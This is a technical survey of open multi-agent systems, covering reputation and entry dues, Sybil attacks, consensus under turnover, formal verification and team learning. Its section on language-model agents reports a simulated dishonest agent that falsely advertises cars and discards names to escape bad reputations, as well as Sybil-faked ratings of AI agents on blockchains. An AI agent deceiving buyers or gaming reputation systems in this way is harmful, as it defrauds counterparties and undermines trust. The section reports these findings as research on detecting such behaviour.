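Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does substantially better if turnover is below 30%, the population is large and mistakes are rare. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In a large population, one player's cheating has almost no effect on how others treat newcomers in the next period, so a cheater who returns under a new name can expect about the same as any honest newcomer. Players will therefore be deterred from cheating only if veterans can expect to do better than newcomers by a certain margin. Having veterans cheat newcomers creates this margin with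 the smallest total loss, because the veteran gains part of what the newcomer loses. If newcomers cheated each other instead, both would lose and no veteran would gain.

The theorem allows a lot of cooperation, but the remaining loss falls on newcomers, who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick found milder versions of such dues in practice. Some eBay sellers, for example, waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but sent them to established buyers immediately.

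### The price of deterring cheaters

The same trade-off applies outside this game. Suppose a member can gain g by cheating once, and a new name costs D in fees or dues. To deter members from cheating and then renaming themselves, D must be slightly higher than g, because some cheaters would have left anyway and never pay for another name. With 5% turnover, a D of 2 deters gains of up to 1.9.

But every honest newcomer pays D too. In a system of 10,000 members with 5% turnover, 500 newcomers arrive per period, and at D = 2 they pay 1,000 units in total. At 10% turnover they pay 2,000. The total paid for the same deterrence rises with turnover, even if nobody is more inclined to cheat.

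How much of a newcomer's loss is wasted depends on the form it takes. In Friedman and Resnick's game, when a veteran cheats a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so half the loss benefits no one. The effort of completing a long registration form is entirely wasted, whereas an entry fee only transfers money from the newcomer to someone else.

Entry fees have other drawbacks. If the system shares the income among its members, some may stay just to collect it, and people who expect a short stay will not earn back their fee. If the money goes elsewhere, the fee may keep out the poor without deterring the rich. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, turnover is 10% and some players care about money only a hundredth as much as others. For these rich players, a fee of F feels like 0.01F, and they have a 90% chance of having to pay it again if they cheat. F must be at least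 111 to outweigh a gain of 1 from cheating. A poor player can expect to earn at most 10 in an average stay of ten periods, so does not join.

A fixed cost also becomes too low as a member's reputation grows. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, modelled an agent whose reputation brings it more business, which also gives it more to steal. In the current period, stealing pays more than honest work if

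[θ − f − κ(1 − a)] · v > R.

Here v is the value customers have entrusted to the agent, θ is the share it can steal, f is its normal fee as a share of v, and R is the cost of starting again. The agent may also have to deposit a fraction κ of v as a stake, which it loses if it cheats, and a is the cost to the agent of tying up each unit of stake. The condition leaves out the cost of doing good work, which adds to the temptation to cheat, and future income, which reduces it.

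Suppose θ = 0.5, f = 0.05 and R = 100, with no stake. An agent entrusted with 200 gains 90 by stealing, which is less than R, the cost of starting again. Once its good record has led others to entrust it with 1,000, it gains 450 by stealing, which is more than R. With a stake of κ = 0.4 and a = 0.05, the gain at 1,000 falls to 70, so theft no longer pays.

A stake suits this problem better than a fixed fee because it grows with the temptation to cheat, and an honest agent gets it back. But it ties up honest agents' money, and someone has to decide who has cheated. The cash bond that Miller and Drexler proposed in 1988 also required such a judge. Friedman and Resnick preferred entry fees to bonds partly because a fee does not.

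### Names that nobody can replace

Friedman and Resnick preferred a system in which an intermediary issues each person only one pseudonym for each "arena", such as a group of support forums or an auction site. Members distrust anyone without one. A cheater then cannot start again under a new trusted name, so honest newcomers do not have to accept poor treatment until they prove themselves.

The intermediary does not need to know who uses which pseudonym. Friedman and Resnick explained the method with an envelope and carbon paper. A member puts a letter with her chosen pseudonym and a sheet of carbon paper into an envelope, seals it and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, so the member has a signed pseudonym that the intermediary has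 never seen. Blind signatures, a cryptographic technique, do the same electronically.

One weakness of the scheme is that it relies on an intermediary that everyone trusts to issue only one pseudonym per person. A cheater might still get more by borrowing other people's real identities. The intermediary may also guess who owns a new pseudonym from when it first appears, unless members wait a random time before using theirs. In a large arena, a bad record affects more of a cheater's activities, but observers can also connect more of an honest person's activities.

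### One party with many names

Whitewashing means using one name after another, whereas in a Sybil attack one party uses many names at once, for instance to write its own references. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), studied the problem in peer-to-peer networks, which often protect a file by storing copies on several machines. If one attacker secretly runs all those machines, the copies offer no protection.

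Douceur asked whether members could tell separate parties from false names without a trusted authority. One approach is to require proof that each name is backed by its own resources, for example by setting a puzzle for each name that keeps an ordinary computer busy for the whole time allowed. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest member can still pass as 50 members. If the tests take place at different times, even one ordinary computer can pass repeatedly under new names.

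Members could instead accept any newcomer that enough existing members vouch for. Suppose a newcomer needs 50 members to vouch for it, and there are 10,000 honest members who test newcomers without coordinating. An attacker with one ordinary computer can present a different name to each group of 50 and so obtain 200 names. Any 50 of these names can then vouch for as many more as the attacker wants.

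A system could rule out the attack only if all members had nearly equal resources, all of them tested every name at the same time, and each name needed more vouchers than there were attackers. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic in a large system. The argument does not settle whether a system can tolerate a limited number of false names, and Douceur accepted that some might.

Many systems that seem to have no authority implicitly depend on one. Douceur's example was a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on the body that allocates those addresses. A change in how machines get addresses could weaken the network's security, even if its own software stayed the same. Identities tied to web domains similarly depend on an authority.

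A trusted authority does not fully solve the problem in practice either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. This usually requires a manual or in-person check, which is expensive in a large system, and the authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### Reputation among language-model agents

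Language-model agents can keep and use reputations without a formula like FIRE's. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had such agents play a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing game and an investment game. The agents described each other's behaviour in words, added a score from −1 to 1, gossiped about third parties, and decided whom to deal with again. In all three games, cooperation survived with this system but collapsed without it. Cooperative agents formed close groups and stopped dealing with those that exploited others.

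The agents' gossip was more often positive than negative, which could be a weakness in a market, where warnings matter. The system also attaches each reputation to an agent's name and ID, so it works only as long as agents keep the same ones.

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which 12 language-model buyers faced 12 sellers for 50 rounds. One dishonest agent controlled zero, three, six or nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. A poor car was worth $5,000, so a buyer who paid $30,000 for one lost $25,000. A seller's reputation was the share of its last ten votes that were positive. When the reputation of one of the dishonest agent's sellers fell below 0.3, the agent dropped that name and started a new one at 0.8. This is much more generous than SPORAS, where a new name starts at the bottom.

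With three false sellers, the dishonest agent received less than 5% of the sellers' revenue. With nine, it received 10–17%, depending on which model the buyers used. Trade also shrank from about ten bids per round to six as buyers became warier, so honest sellers probably lost business too. The false sellers' reputations fell to 0.4–0.5 while honest sellers' stayed close to 1, but the buyers did not use this difference consistently.

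Instructions to check prices and reputations against the sellers' descriptions cut the dishonest agent's share by about 30% when it had six names. Karten and colleagues also trained a small model to act as a buyer. Training raised the share of false sellers it detected from 88% to 92%, but the trained model bought from honest sellers only 17–33% of the time. The main experiment had only three runs per setting.

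Evidence from real use is less encouraging. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers. They examined more than 150,000 ratings on three blockchains up to May 2026. Anyone can register an agent. The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but it identifies owners only by blockchain address, and one person can have many addresses.

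| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as part of a Sybil attack | Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | Rated agents with no valid ratings after removal of flagged ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | $0.055 | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | $0.0042 | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | $0.0027 | 86.8% |

In terms of the earlier trade-off, D was at most a few cents, so cheating could pay even on very small jobs.

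Some recent proposals accept that false names will exist and try to limit what an attacker can gain from them. *AgentValve* (2026) describes a network in which each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, and these limits determine how much a client's agent may pay a provider. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates ratings from past payments instead of reviews. One of its methods treats payments as pipes and measures how much can flow from a buyer to a provider it is considering, through providers and customers the buyer is already connected to. If a cheater's sham customers have together paid only $3 to providers in the buyer's network, no more than $3 can flow through them, however many there are.

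Ramji and colleagues tested their methods on 66 million payments by AI agents, with simulated attackers who targeted 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost about 20% of what those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times as hard as with a standard method that relies on similarities between buyers. An honest newcomer still starts without connections and has to win customers from the existing network, which is another form of dues. The protection may also be small in absolute terms, because the payments averaged about nine cents and a fifth of a buyer's past spending could be far less than a provider might steal on one large job.

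## Averaging while members come and go: what can still be guaranteed

Reputation systems and entry dues guard against members who might cheat, but turnover causes trouble even when every member is honest and follows the same rule. The simplest case with a full mathematical treatment is a group of sensors that tries to agree on an average while some sensors leave and others arrive. Hendrickx and Martin (2017) analysed this case in *Open Multi-Agent Systems*, with replacements at random times. An earlier paper, from 2016, had replacements on a fixed schedule.

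### Averaging in pairs

Suppose a building has ten temperature sensors, each with its own initial reading. At every step, two randomly chosen sensors both adopt the average of their values, so a sensor at 18 °C and one at 22 °C both move to 20 °C. This method, called gossip averaging, needs no central computer, and no sensor needs a count of the others.

Let V be the variance within the group, which is the mean squared distance between the sensors' values and the group's average. When two sensors with values x and y average, the sum of squared distances falls by (x − y)²/2, while the group's average stays the same. Over all pairs of different sensors in a group of n, this multiplies the expected V by 1 − 1/(n − 1). (Hendrickx and Martin let a draw pick the same agent twice, which wastes the step and makes the factor 1 − 1/n.)

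With ten sensors, each step therefore removes a ninth of the disagreement. If the initial readings are independent with variance σ², the expected V starts at 0.9σ² and falls below 0.01σ² after 39 steps. In a closed group, it shrinks to zero.

Now let a fraction p of the steps be replacements. A random sensor leaves, and a new one takes its place with a fresh reading. To keep the formulas short, measure all readings as deviations from their long-run mean, so that newcomers' values have mean zero and variance σ². Let A be the expected square of the group's average. The level at which V settles follows in three steps:

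1. If a sensor with value x leaves and one with value y arrives, the group's average moves by (y − x)/n. The mean of the squared values, which equals V + A, becomes (V + A)(1 − 1/n) + σ²/n, and A becomes A(1 − 2/n) + (A + V + σ²)/n². Subtracting the second from the first gives the new variance: V′ = V(1 − 1/n − 1/n²) + A(n − 1)/n² + σ²(n − 1)/n².

2. Pairwise averaging does not affect A, so in the long run replacements must leave it unchanged too. This requires A = (V + σ²)/(2n − 1).

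3. V stops changing when averaging removes as much disagreement as replacements add, so (1 − p)V/(n − 1) = p(V′ − V). Substituting the results of the first two steps gives

V = 2p(n − 1)²σ² / [n(2n − 1 − p)].

For ten sensors, V settles near 0.09σ² if one step in ten is a replacement, and near 0.44σ² if one in two is. If σ is 2 °C, the sensors typically differ from their average by 0.6 °C in the first case and 1.3 °C in the second. In the first case, a sensor takes part in 18 averagings before it leaves, but in the second it takes part in only two.

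Adding sensors does not help, because V approaches pσ² in a large group. With a thousand sensors and one replacement in ten steps, V still settles near 0.1σ². Monnoyer de Galland, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond*, found a similar rule for groups whose size varies because arrivals and departures happen separately. The long-run disagreement is at most about σ²/γ, where γ is the rate of averaging divided by the rate of departure, both per member.

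Arrivals alone can keep disagreement high, even if nobody leaves. Hendrickx and Martin considered a group that only grows. If, on average, five pairs in the whole group average their values between one arrival and the next, however large the group has become, the disagreement settles at σ²/6. If the same group waited until everyone had arrived and then did the same number of averagings, the disagreement would be about 25 times lower. A system that can stop admitting members while it computes can therefore reach much closer agreement.

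These figures are averages over many runs, and Hendrickx and Martin left open how much single runs vary. For example, if a newcomer reads 6 °C higher than the other nine sensors, which agree exactly, V jumps from zero to 3.24. That is almost ten times the long-run level of 0.34 that V has with one replacement in ten steps.

### Agreeing on the wrong number

Members can agree closely on a wrong average. Suppose three sensors with readings of 10, 20 and 30 have converged to 20, and then the sensor that read 30 leaves. The other two still hold 20, although their own readings average 15. Gossip averaging has no step that removes a departed member's contribution, so the contribution fades only as newcomers dilute it.

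Even if replacements are so rare that the group reaches full agreement before each one, the agreed value differs from the average of the present members' readings, with a mean squared error of σ²(1/n − 1/(2n − 1)). For the ten sensors this is 0.047σ², a typical error of about 0.4 °C. With one replacement in ten steps, the sensors' total mean squared error, including their disagreement, is 0.13σ², a typical error of about 0.7 °C.

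A departing sensor can prevent this by handing over a correction. Suppose each sensor stores a total and a count, and estimates the average by dividing the total by the count. In the example, the departing sensor holds a total of 20 and a count of 1. If it hands −10 to a neighbour and keeps its count, the remaining two sensors hold a total of 30 and a count of 2, which gives the correct average of 15. If it hands over both its total and its count, they hold 60 and 3, and continue to estimate the average of every sensor that has ever taken part.

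*Distributed Coordination Algorithms with Efficient Communication for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Hu, Johansson and Rikos, 2026) presents algorithms built on handovers of this kind. One computes the average of the current members once membership settles. Another works even if members never stop joining and leaving, but it computes the average over all past and present members. Both reach an exact answer, up to rounding, in a finite number of steps.

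The guarantee holds only if every member that leaves has a remaining neighbour that can take over its stored value. If messages take time to process, members may send only to neighbours that are certain to remain for the longest possible delay. A sensor whose battery fails without warning meets neither condition.

### Bounded error instead of convergence

If departures are not orderly, a more realistic goal is to keep the error within a known limit. *Stability of Open Multi-Agent Systems and Applications to Dynamic Consensus* (Franceschelli and Frasca, 2019) defines stability for systems whose membership keeps changing.

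Franceschelli and Frasca define the target at any moment as the state in which the system would settle if its membership and inputs stopped changing. This target moves whenever a member joins or leaves. They also adjust the distance between the members' values and the target for the group's size. If every member is off by 1, the ordinary distance is 2 for four members and 10 for a hundred, so they divide by √n, where n is the number of members, which gives 1 in both cases.

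Their theorem has four conditions:

- While membership is fixed, each step shrinks the distance between any two possible states by at least a factor γ below 1.

- From one step to the next, the target moves by at most B.

- Newcomers' starting values add at most H to the distance.

- The group does not shrink too fast. Each step leaves at least a share β² of the members, where β is greater than γ.

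The last condition is necessary because the members with the smallest errors might be the ones that leave, which raises the average error of the rest. If e is the adjusted distance, these conditions give

e(next step) ≤ (γ/β)·e + B + H.

Old errors therefore fade while new ones keep arriving, and in the long run e cannot stay above

R = (B + H)/(1 − γ/β).

With γ = 0.9, R is 10(B + H) if the group never shrinks, and 19.5(B + H) if it can lose 10% of its members in a step. If it can lose 19%, the theorem gives no limit.

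Franceschelli and Frasca applied this to an algorithm in which each sensor moves its estimate towards its neighbours' estimates but also back towards its own reading. This pull towards its own reading makes the influence of departed members fade. It also keeps the estimates slightly apart, so the sensors do not reach the exact average even in a closed group.

In a simulation that started with 200 agents, at each step an agent left with probability 6% and another joined with probability 10%. The distance to the target stayed bounded, as the theorem guarantees, but the guaranteed bound was more than 17, even though all the readings lay between 0 and 1. The theorem rules out errors that grow indefinitely, but its bound was too large to serve as a safety margin in this simulation.

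*Optimization and Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Deplano, Bastianello and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of analysis from averaging to problems such as training a shared classifier on data that members hold separately. In the paper's simulations, the distance from the best solution was proportional to the rates of arrival and departure but stayed bounded, and it fell to zero once membership stopped changing. The method can also track the median, which is much less sensitive than the average to a single extreme reading.

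A departure can split the network as well as disturb its values if the departing agent connected two parts of it. *Multi-cluster distributed optimization in open multi-agent systems over directed graphs* (2025) describes a simulation in which the whole network worked towards one solution while a particular agent was present, but split into clusters with separate solutions without it. Errors shrank while membership was stable and sometimes spiked when agents joined or left.

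### The best that any algorithm could do

Better algorithms can reduce these errors, but not below a certain limit. Monnoyer de Galland and Hendrickx (2020), in *Fundamental Performance Limitations for Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, derived such a limit by considering ideal agents that have unlimited memory, share all their information, and are given the group's size, the replacement rate and the distribution of newcomers' values.

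Even ideal agents have to work with old information. If each member leaves at rate λ, the member who gave a reading of age s is still present with probability q = e^(−λs). The best guess for the value now held in that member's place is q times the old reading, with an expected squared error of (1 − q²)σ². For instance, if q = 0.8, the best guess is 0.8 times the old reading, and the expected squared error is 0.36σ².

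In the more generous of two models, an agent occasionally receives the latest information from all the others at once, and a newcomer inherits its predecessor's memory. If this happens ρ times during an average stay, the long-run mean squared error of any algorithm is at least

[(n − 1)/n²] · σ²/(1 + ρ/2).

For ten sensors and ρ = 18, this is 0.009σ². Gossip averaging, with the same number of contacts per stay, had an error of 0.13σ², about 14 times as much. If the sensors knew the long-run mean, they would do better not to communicate and always answer with that mean, which would give an error of 0.1σ².

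The other model allows only exchanges between pairs, and departing agents take their memory with them. This raises the lower limit on error, because information takes time to spread. In simulations with 5, 10 and 20 agents, the error of gossip averaging was still far above both limits. Larger groups lowered the limits but barely changed gossip's error, which suggests that an algorithm could benefit from knowing how many members there are.

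Hu and colleagues' exact answers are consistent with these limits because their algorithms either wait for membership to settle or include past members in the average, and their model draws all participants from a finite list of nodes.

### Checking a property for any number of members

A limit on the average error may be enough for a heating system, but not for a railway that must never have two trains in the same tunnel. For requirements like this, engineers can use model checking, in which a program searches every state a model can reach for one that breaks the requirement. In an open system this search might never end, because one more agent can always join.

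*Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) presents ways around this for some systems. In its model, all agents are copies of one template, which specifies an agent's possible states, what it may do in each and how its state then changes. Everything else, such as the tunnel's signal, is the environment. At any moment, a new copy can appear in its initial state and any existing copy can vanish. The requirement that no two trains are ever in the tunnel at once applies to all agents without naming them.

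The method turns the open system into a family of closed ones:

1. It adds two states to the template, one for an agent that has not yet joined and one for an agent that has left for good.

2. A closed group of n such agents can then reproduce every run in which at most n agents ever join.

3. Kouvaros and colleagues assume that only finitely many agents join in any one run. If some run breaks the requirement, a closed group of some size will therefore break it too.

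4. The open system is safe if closed groups of every size are safe.

This still leaves infinitely many sizes to check, unless the system has a cutoff, which is a number of agents large enough to produce every kind of behaviour that matters for the requirement. If the cutoff is five and the requirement holds for all groups of up to five agents, it also holds for every larger group.

Not every system has a cutoff, and a cutoff that holds for a fixed membership may fail when agents can join late. Kouvaros and colleagues proved that it still holds if a newcomer has to wait for the next action that all agents take together and is in the same state as the others afterwards. Fishmarket's rule that buyers may enter only between rounds has much the same purpose.

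An algorithm can always decide the question for one class of systems, in which an agent reacts to which actions the others take, but not to how many agents take them or which agents they are. Some robot swarms work this way.

No algorithm can decide the question for every open system. Kouvaros and colleagues proved this by showing that agents can act as the memory of a simple computer. The number of agents in a given state serves as a counter, and the environment runs the program. To raise a counter, the environment waits for a newcomer if necessary. The machine is unreliable because a departure lowers a counter without an instruction from the program. Earlier work had proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it always halts from every starting state. A general method for verifying open systems would decide this too, so no such method can exist.

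It may still be possible to prove properties of particular systems. An earlier paper, *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, identified conditions under which a finite model can stand in for an open system. Proof assistants, which are programs that check each step of a proof, are another option. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) argues that they allow more general analyses than model checkers, which usually support only particular kinds of model.

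### A train that vanishes in the tunnel

Kouvaros and colleagues tested their software, MCMAS-OP, on a version of the railway tunnel that Jamroga and colleagues also used. A signal turns red when a train enters and green when it leaves the tunnel. Any number of trains may join or leave the system. The software checked three requirements:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| The signal is red whenever a train is in the tunnel | Holds |
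| Two trains are never in the tunnel together | Holds |
| A red signal always turns green eventually | Fails |

The third requirement fails because a train may leave the system while it is in the tunnel. The train then never sends the message that it has come out, so the signal stays red forever. This stops traffic but does not cause a collision.

Adding a timer that turns the signal green after an hour could cause the collision that the signal should prevent, because the train may have only lost radio contact and still be in the tunnel. It would be safer to require independent evidence that the tunnel is empty, such as a reading from a track sensor.

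The model had only 45 reachable states, and the software built it in about two milliseconds. A second example, in which robots had to stop within a target zone on a short track, had 1.49 million states and took 30 seconds. All three of its requirements held. Both are textbook problems, and the developers' page, *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems*, describes the software as experimental.

### What newcomers have to be like

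All these guarantees depend on assumptions about agents that have not arrived yet. In the averaging models, newcomers' readings come from a fixed distribution, the agents that leave are chosen at random, and everyone follows the averaging rule. If one member of a closed group never changes its value, whether through a fault or on purpose, gossip averaging eventually brings all the others to that value. Franceschelli and Frasca do not require a particular distribution, but they need a limit on how far newcomers' values can be from the target.

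The verification method requires every newcomer to behave as its template allows. Kouvaros and colleagues note that they could extend it to several templates, but the number must be finite and the designer must know them all. The method therefore does not cover a heating firm's secret scheduler, because the designer has no template for it.

An electronic institution might offer a way around this. Its designer could write a template for an outsider that can send, at any time, any message its governor allows. If no run of that template breaks a safety rule, no actual program behind the governor can break it either. The template would also have to cover silence and sudden departure, and the proof would apply only to what passes through the governor.

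Other designs check newcomers before they join. *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026) presents a control method for vehicles that keep updating their plans as they move. The vehicles continue to avoid collisions as others join and leave, provided each newcomer has a workable plan and starts with a safe set, a range of positions and motions reserved for it, that does not overlap with anyone else's. The method's other assumptions must also continue to hold. The method was tested on a simulated four-way junction where the set of cars kept changing. This kind of guarantee can hold even if membership never stops changing, but a newcomer may have to wait when the junction is full.

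For language-model agents, even a permissive template is hard to combine with a complete proof, because their messages can contain almost anything. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no earlier work that formally verified whether such agents follow a negotiation protocol. It proposes software that checks each message against fixed rules during the negotiation and runs fast enough for a live system. This can catch an invalid offer when it arrives, but it cannot prove in advance that a series of valid offers will never lead to a bad outcome.

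## Firefighting robots that leave and return: planning and learning with a changing team

Even when a proof limits what can go wrong in an open system, each agent still has to decide what to do when a teammate disappears. Researchers usually study this decision with simulated wildfires like those in the earlier examples. Eck, Soh and Doshi (2023) note in *Decision Making in Open Multiagent Systems* that firefighting robots may leave to refill and then return, or may break down and leave for good.

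### Three robots and two fires

Suppose robots R1, R2 and R3 are within range of two fires. The large fire shrinks only while two robots fight it, and the small one needs one robot. Each fire takes two steps to put out, and burns out if it is still alight after the second step. The team gains 4 points for putting out the large fire and 2 for the small one, and loses the same amount if that fire burns out.

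With a fixed team, the best plan sends R1 and R2 to the large fire and R3 to the small one, which earns 6 points. Suppose R2 runs out of suppressant after the first step and leaves without notice. If the others keep to the plan, R3 puts out the small fire but R1 cannot put out the large one alone, and the team scores 2 − 4 = −2. If R3 had known that R2 was gone, it could have joined R1 at the large fire, and the team would have scored 4 − 2 = 2.

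The right choice also depends on whether R2 will return. If R2 refills in time for the second step with probability r, R3 can expect the following score by staying at the small fire:

2 + 4r − 4(1 − r) = 8r − 2.

This is more than 2 if r is above one half. At r = 0.6, staying earns 2.8 points on average, but the large fire has a 40% chance of burning out. Someone responsible for safety might prefer the certain 2 points.

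Future fires also affect R3's choice. If R3 has enough suppressant for only one more step, it may do better to save that suppressant for a larger fire that is likely to start nearby. R3 therefore has to estimate which robots are present, which will return, and which tasks will appear.

### Why the usual models do not fit

The standard model for a team whose members each see only part of the situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It lists the agents, the possible states of the world, and each agent's possible actions and observations. It also gives the probability of each change of state and a reward that the whole team shares.

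These lists are fixed, so R2 would still have to choose an action after leaving, and the robots would have no action for an unlisted fire. Ordinary neural networks have a similar problem because they take an input of fixed length and produce a fixed number of outputs. Designers can fill the places of absent robots and fires with blanks, but they then have to set a maximum number of each in advance.

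*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of methods for predicting what other agents will do, found that nearly all of them assumed a closed system. *TANDEM* (Saleh Abadi, Eck and Soh, 2026) describes an open Dec-POMDP, in which only some of the listed agents are active at each step. The model gives the probabilities of the next active group and the next state. *TANDEM* adds the current tasks to the state, so a robot can choose to fight a fire only while that fire is burning. The model can represent robots that leave and return, but it still has to list every robot that might ever take part.

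The problem also grows quickly with the size of the team. In the simplest approach, a robot records whether each neighbour is present, so each neighbour doubles the number of states. Two neighbours multiply it by 4, and 40 by about 1.1 trillion. The number of joint actions grows similarly. Three robots with three options each have 27 joint actions, while 50 robots with four options each have about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

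### Modelling a sample of neighbours

In *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*, Eck, Shah and colleagues (2019) made this manageable for up to 50 robots that could not communicate. Each robot keeps a separate model of each neighbour, including whether that neighbour is present, so the size of the problem grows in proportion to the number of neighbours instead of doubling with each one. The planner also counts how many robots of each kind take each action, ignoring which robots they are. For three identical robots with three options, this reduces 27 joint actions to 10 combinations.

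The planner saves more work by modelling only a sample of the neighbours, as a pollster questions only some voters. To estimate the share of N similar neighbours that will take an action, with an error of at most e, a robot has to model at least

n = Nc / (N − 1 + c), where c = (t/2e)².

Here t depends on the desired confidence and is about 2 for 95%. With 50 neighbours, a robot needs to model 34 for an error of 0.1, or 18 for an error of 0.2. An error of 0.2 means misjudging the number by up to 10 robots. The fires in the tests needed 10, 20 or 30 robots at once, so a robot that far off could fail to notice that a fire has too few.

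Each robot then simulates many possible futures, including departures and returns, and chooses the action with the best average result. This method scored significantly higher than two simpler methods in four of five settings and matched the better of them in the fifth. In the four more complicated settings, robots did better when they modelled fewer neighbours, because they had only 5 or 20 seconds to plan and could use the time saved to simulate more futures. An older planner had produced no usable plan for 10 robots after almost a week.

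Robots in these tests could leave and return, but no new ones joined. Each robot also assumed that its neighbours used a simpler version of its own reasoning, which would be a risky assumption about robots from another manufacturer.

### Unfamiliar teammates

Research on ad hoc teamwork drops that assumption. It trains a single agent, the learner, to cooperate with teammates that it has not trained with and does not control. In open ad hoc teamwork, the teammates also come and go without notice. Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, presented the first method designed for this problem, called GPL. It works as follows:

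1. One neural network observes how each teammate behaves and summarises this in a list of numbers, the teammate's type.

2. Another network uses the types to predict how likely each teammate is to take each action.

3. A third network estimates how much each agent's action, and each pair of actions, contributes to the learner's future reward. The total value of a joint action is the sum of these contributions: Q = Σⱼ Qⱼ(aⱼ) + Σⱼₖ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ).

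4. The learner averages this value over its teammates' likely actions, and chooses its own action accordingly.

GPL uses graph networks, which treat each agent as a point in a network and apply the same calculation to every point and every pair of points. When a teammate leaves, its terms drop out of the sums. The method also reduces computation in larger teams. Five agents with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions, but GPL needs 25 values for single actions and 250 for pairs of actions.

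Rahman and colleagues trained GPL in three games with teams of up to three agents, then tested it with teams of up to five. The table shows average rewards for the better version of GPL and for other methods.

| Method | Collecting objects | Hunting in packs | Defending a fort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL | 2.40 | 37.61 | 16.82 |
| Best other method that trains one learner | 2.07 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| MADDPG, which trains a whole team together | 0.91 | 19.20 | −4.83 |
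| DGN, which trains a whole team together | 0.64 | 2.18 | −5.98 |

Agents trained as a team did better with their training partners than with these unfamiliar ones, so skill within one team is weak evidence of skill with strangers. The test teammates came from the same set of types as in training, so the results show that GPL can cope with larger teams, but don't show whether it can cope with new kinds of behaviour.

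*A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) extended GPL to cases where some teammates are out of sight. The methods that best tracked whether hidden teammates were present earned lower rewards than another method, which represented the rest of the situation and the teammates' actions more accurately. That method also coped better with new team sizes and with teammates it had not encountered in training.

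### PLATO

GPL trains one learner among teammates with fixed policies, and a policy here means a rule for choosing actions. PLATO instead trains a whole team for changes in both its membership and its tasks. Each robot chooses an action in three stages:

1. It summarises the robots present by the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of each feature, such as position or suppressant level. If three robots have 2, 1 and 0 units of suppressant, these four numbers are 1, 0.67, 0 and 2. If the empty robot leaves, they become 1.5, 0.25, 1 and 2. A network turns the summary into a "query".

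2. A network turns the features of each current fire into a "key". One extra key stands for doing nothing.

3. The robot scores each key against the query and converts the scores into probabilities. For example, it might fight fire A with probability 60%, fight fire B with 30%, and do nothing with 10%.

The list of options therefore matches the fires that are burning. If a new fire takes half the probability in this example, the other options fall to 30%, 15% and 5%, and fire A is still twice as likely to be chosen as fire B. When robots leave or arrive, the query changes. A second network, the critic, runs only during training. It takes the whole situation as input, in the form of a graph of robots and fires, and estimates how well the team will do.

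One weakness of the summary is that it omits the number of robots. Two robots at opposite corners of a square produce the same four numbers for each coordinate as four robots, one at each corner. If their tanks are equally full, the query is also the same, even though four robots could put out a fire that two could not.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues tested PLATO only on wildfires, in runs of 100 steps. They compared it with DGN and DICG, which coordinate agents through graphs, MOHITO, which handles changing tasks, and four simple rules. The table shows average scores in the most open setting, where fires both spread and start at random, and each attempt by a robot to refill has a 60% chance of success.

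| Method | 2×3 grid, 3 robots | 3×3 grid, 3 robots | 4×4 grid, 6 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO | 76 | 81 | 149 |
| DICG | 71 | 41 | 74 |
| DGN | 69 | 32 | 64 |
| MOHITO | 58 | 47 | 34 |
| Weakest fire first | 64 | 37 | 49 |
| Strongest fire first | 63 | 14 | 81 |
| Random choice | 34 | 1 | 36 |
| Do nothing | −6 | −12 | −18 |

The four learned methods scored about the same in a closed setting, so PLATO's advantage appeared only with openness. But the score is a poor guide to safety. On the 4×4 grid, PLATO's score was twice DICG's, mainly because PLATO put out 81 fires per run while DICG put out 45. PLATO still let 3.6 fires burn out, compared with 4.6 for DICG and 6 for doing nothing.

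### Learning the wrong lesson from a departure

Departures can also distort training. If R2 leaves in the three-robot example, R3 scores 2 by moving to the large fire and −2 by staying. Both results fall short of the 6 points the full team expected, so training discourages whichever action R3 tried.

*Turnover-Orthogonal Credit Assignment for Open-Team Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) proposes judging an action against the average result after the same departure. If R3 is equally likely to move or stay, that average is 0. Moving earns a credit of 2 and staying a credit of −2, which teaches R3 to fill the gap. In a controlled test, this method scored 341 and a standard method 319. Giving the standard method information about departures, without separating their effect, did not raise its score.

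The method assumes that the agents' actions do not cause the departures. This is true when a robot breaks down at random, but not when it leaves to refill its tank, because its own actions used up the suppressant. Removing the whole effect of such a departure could teach robots to waste suppressant.

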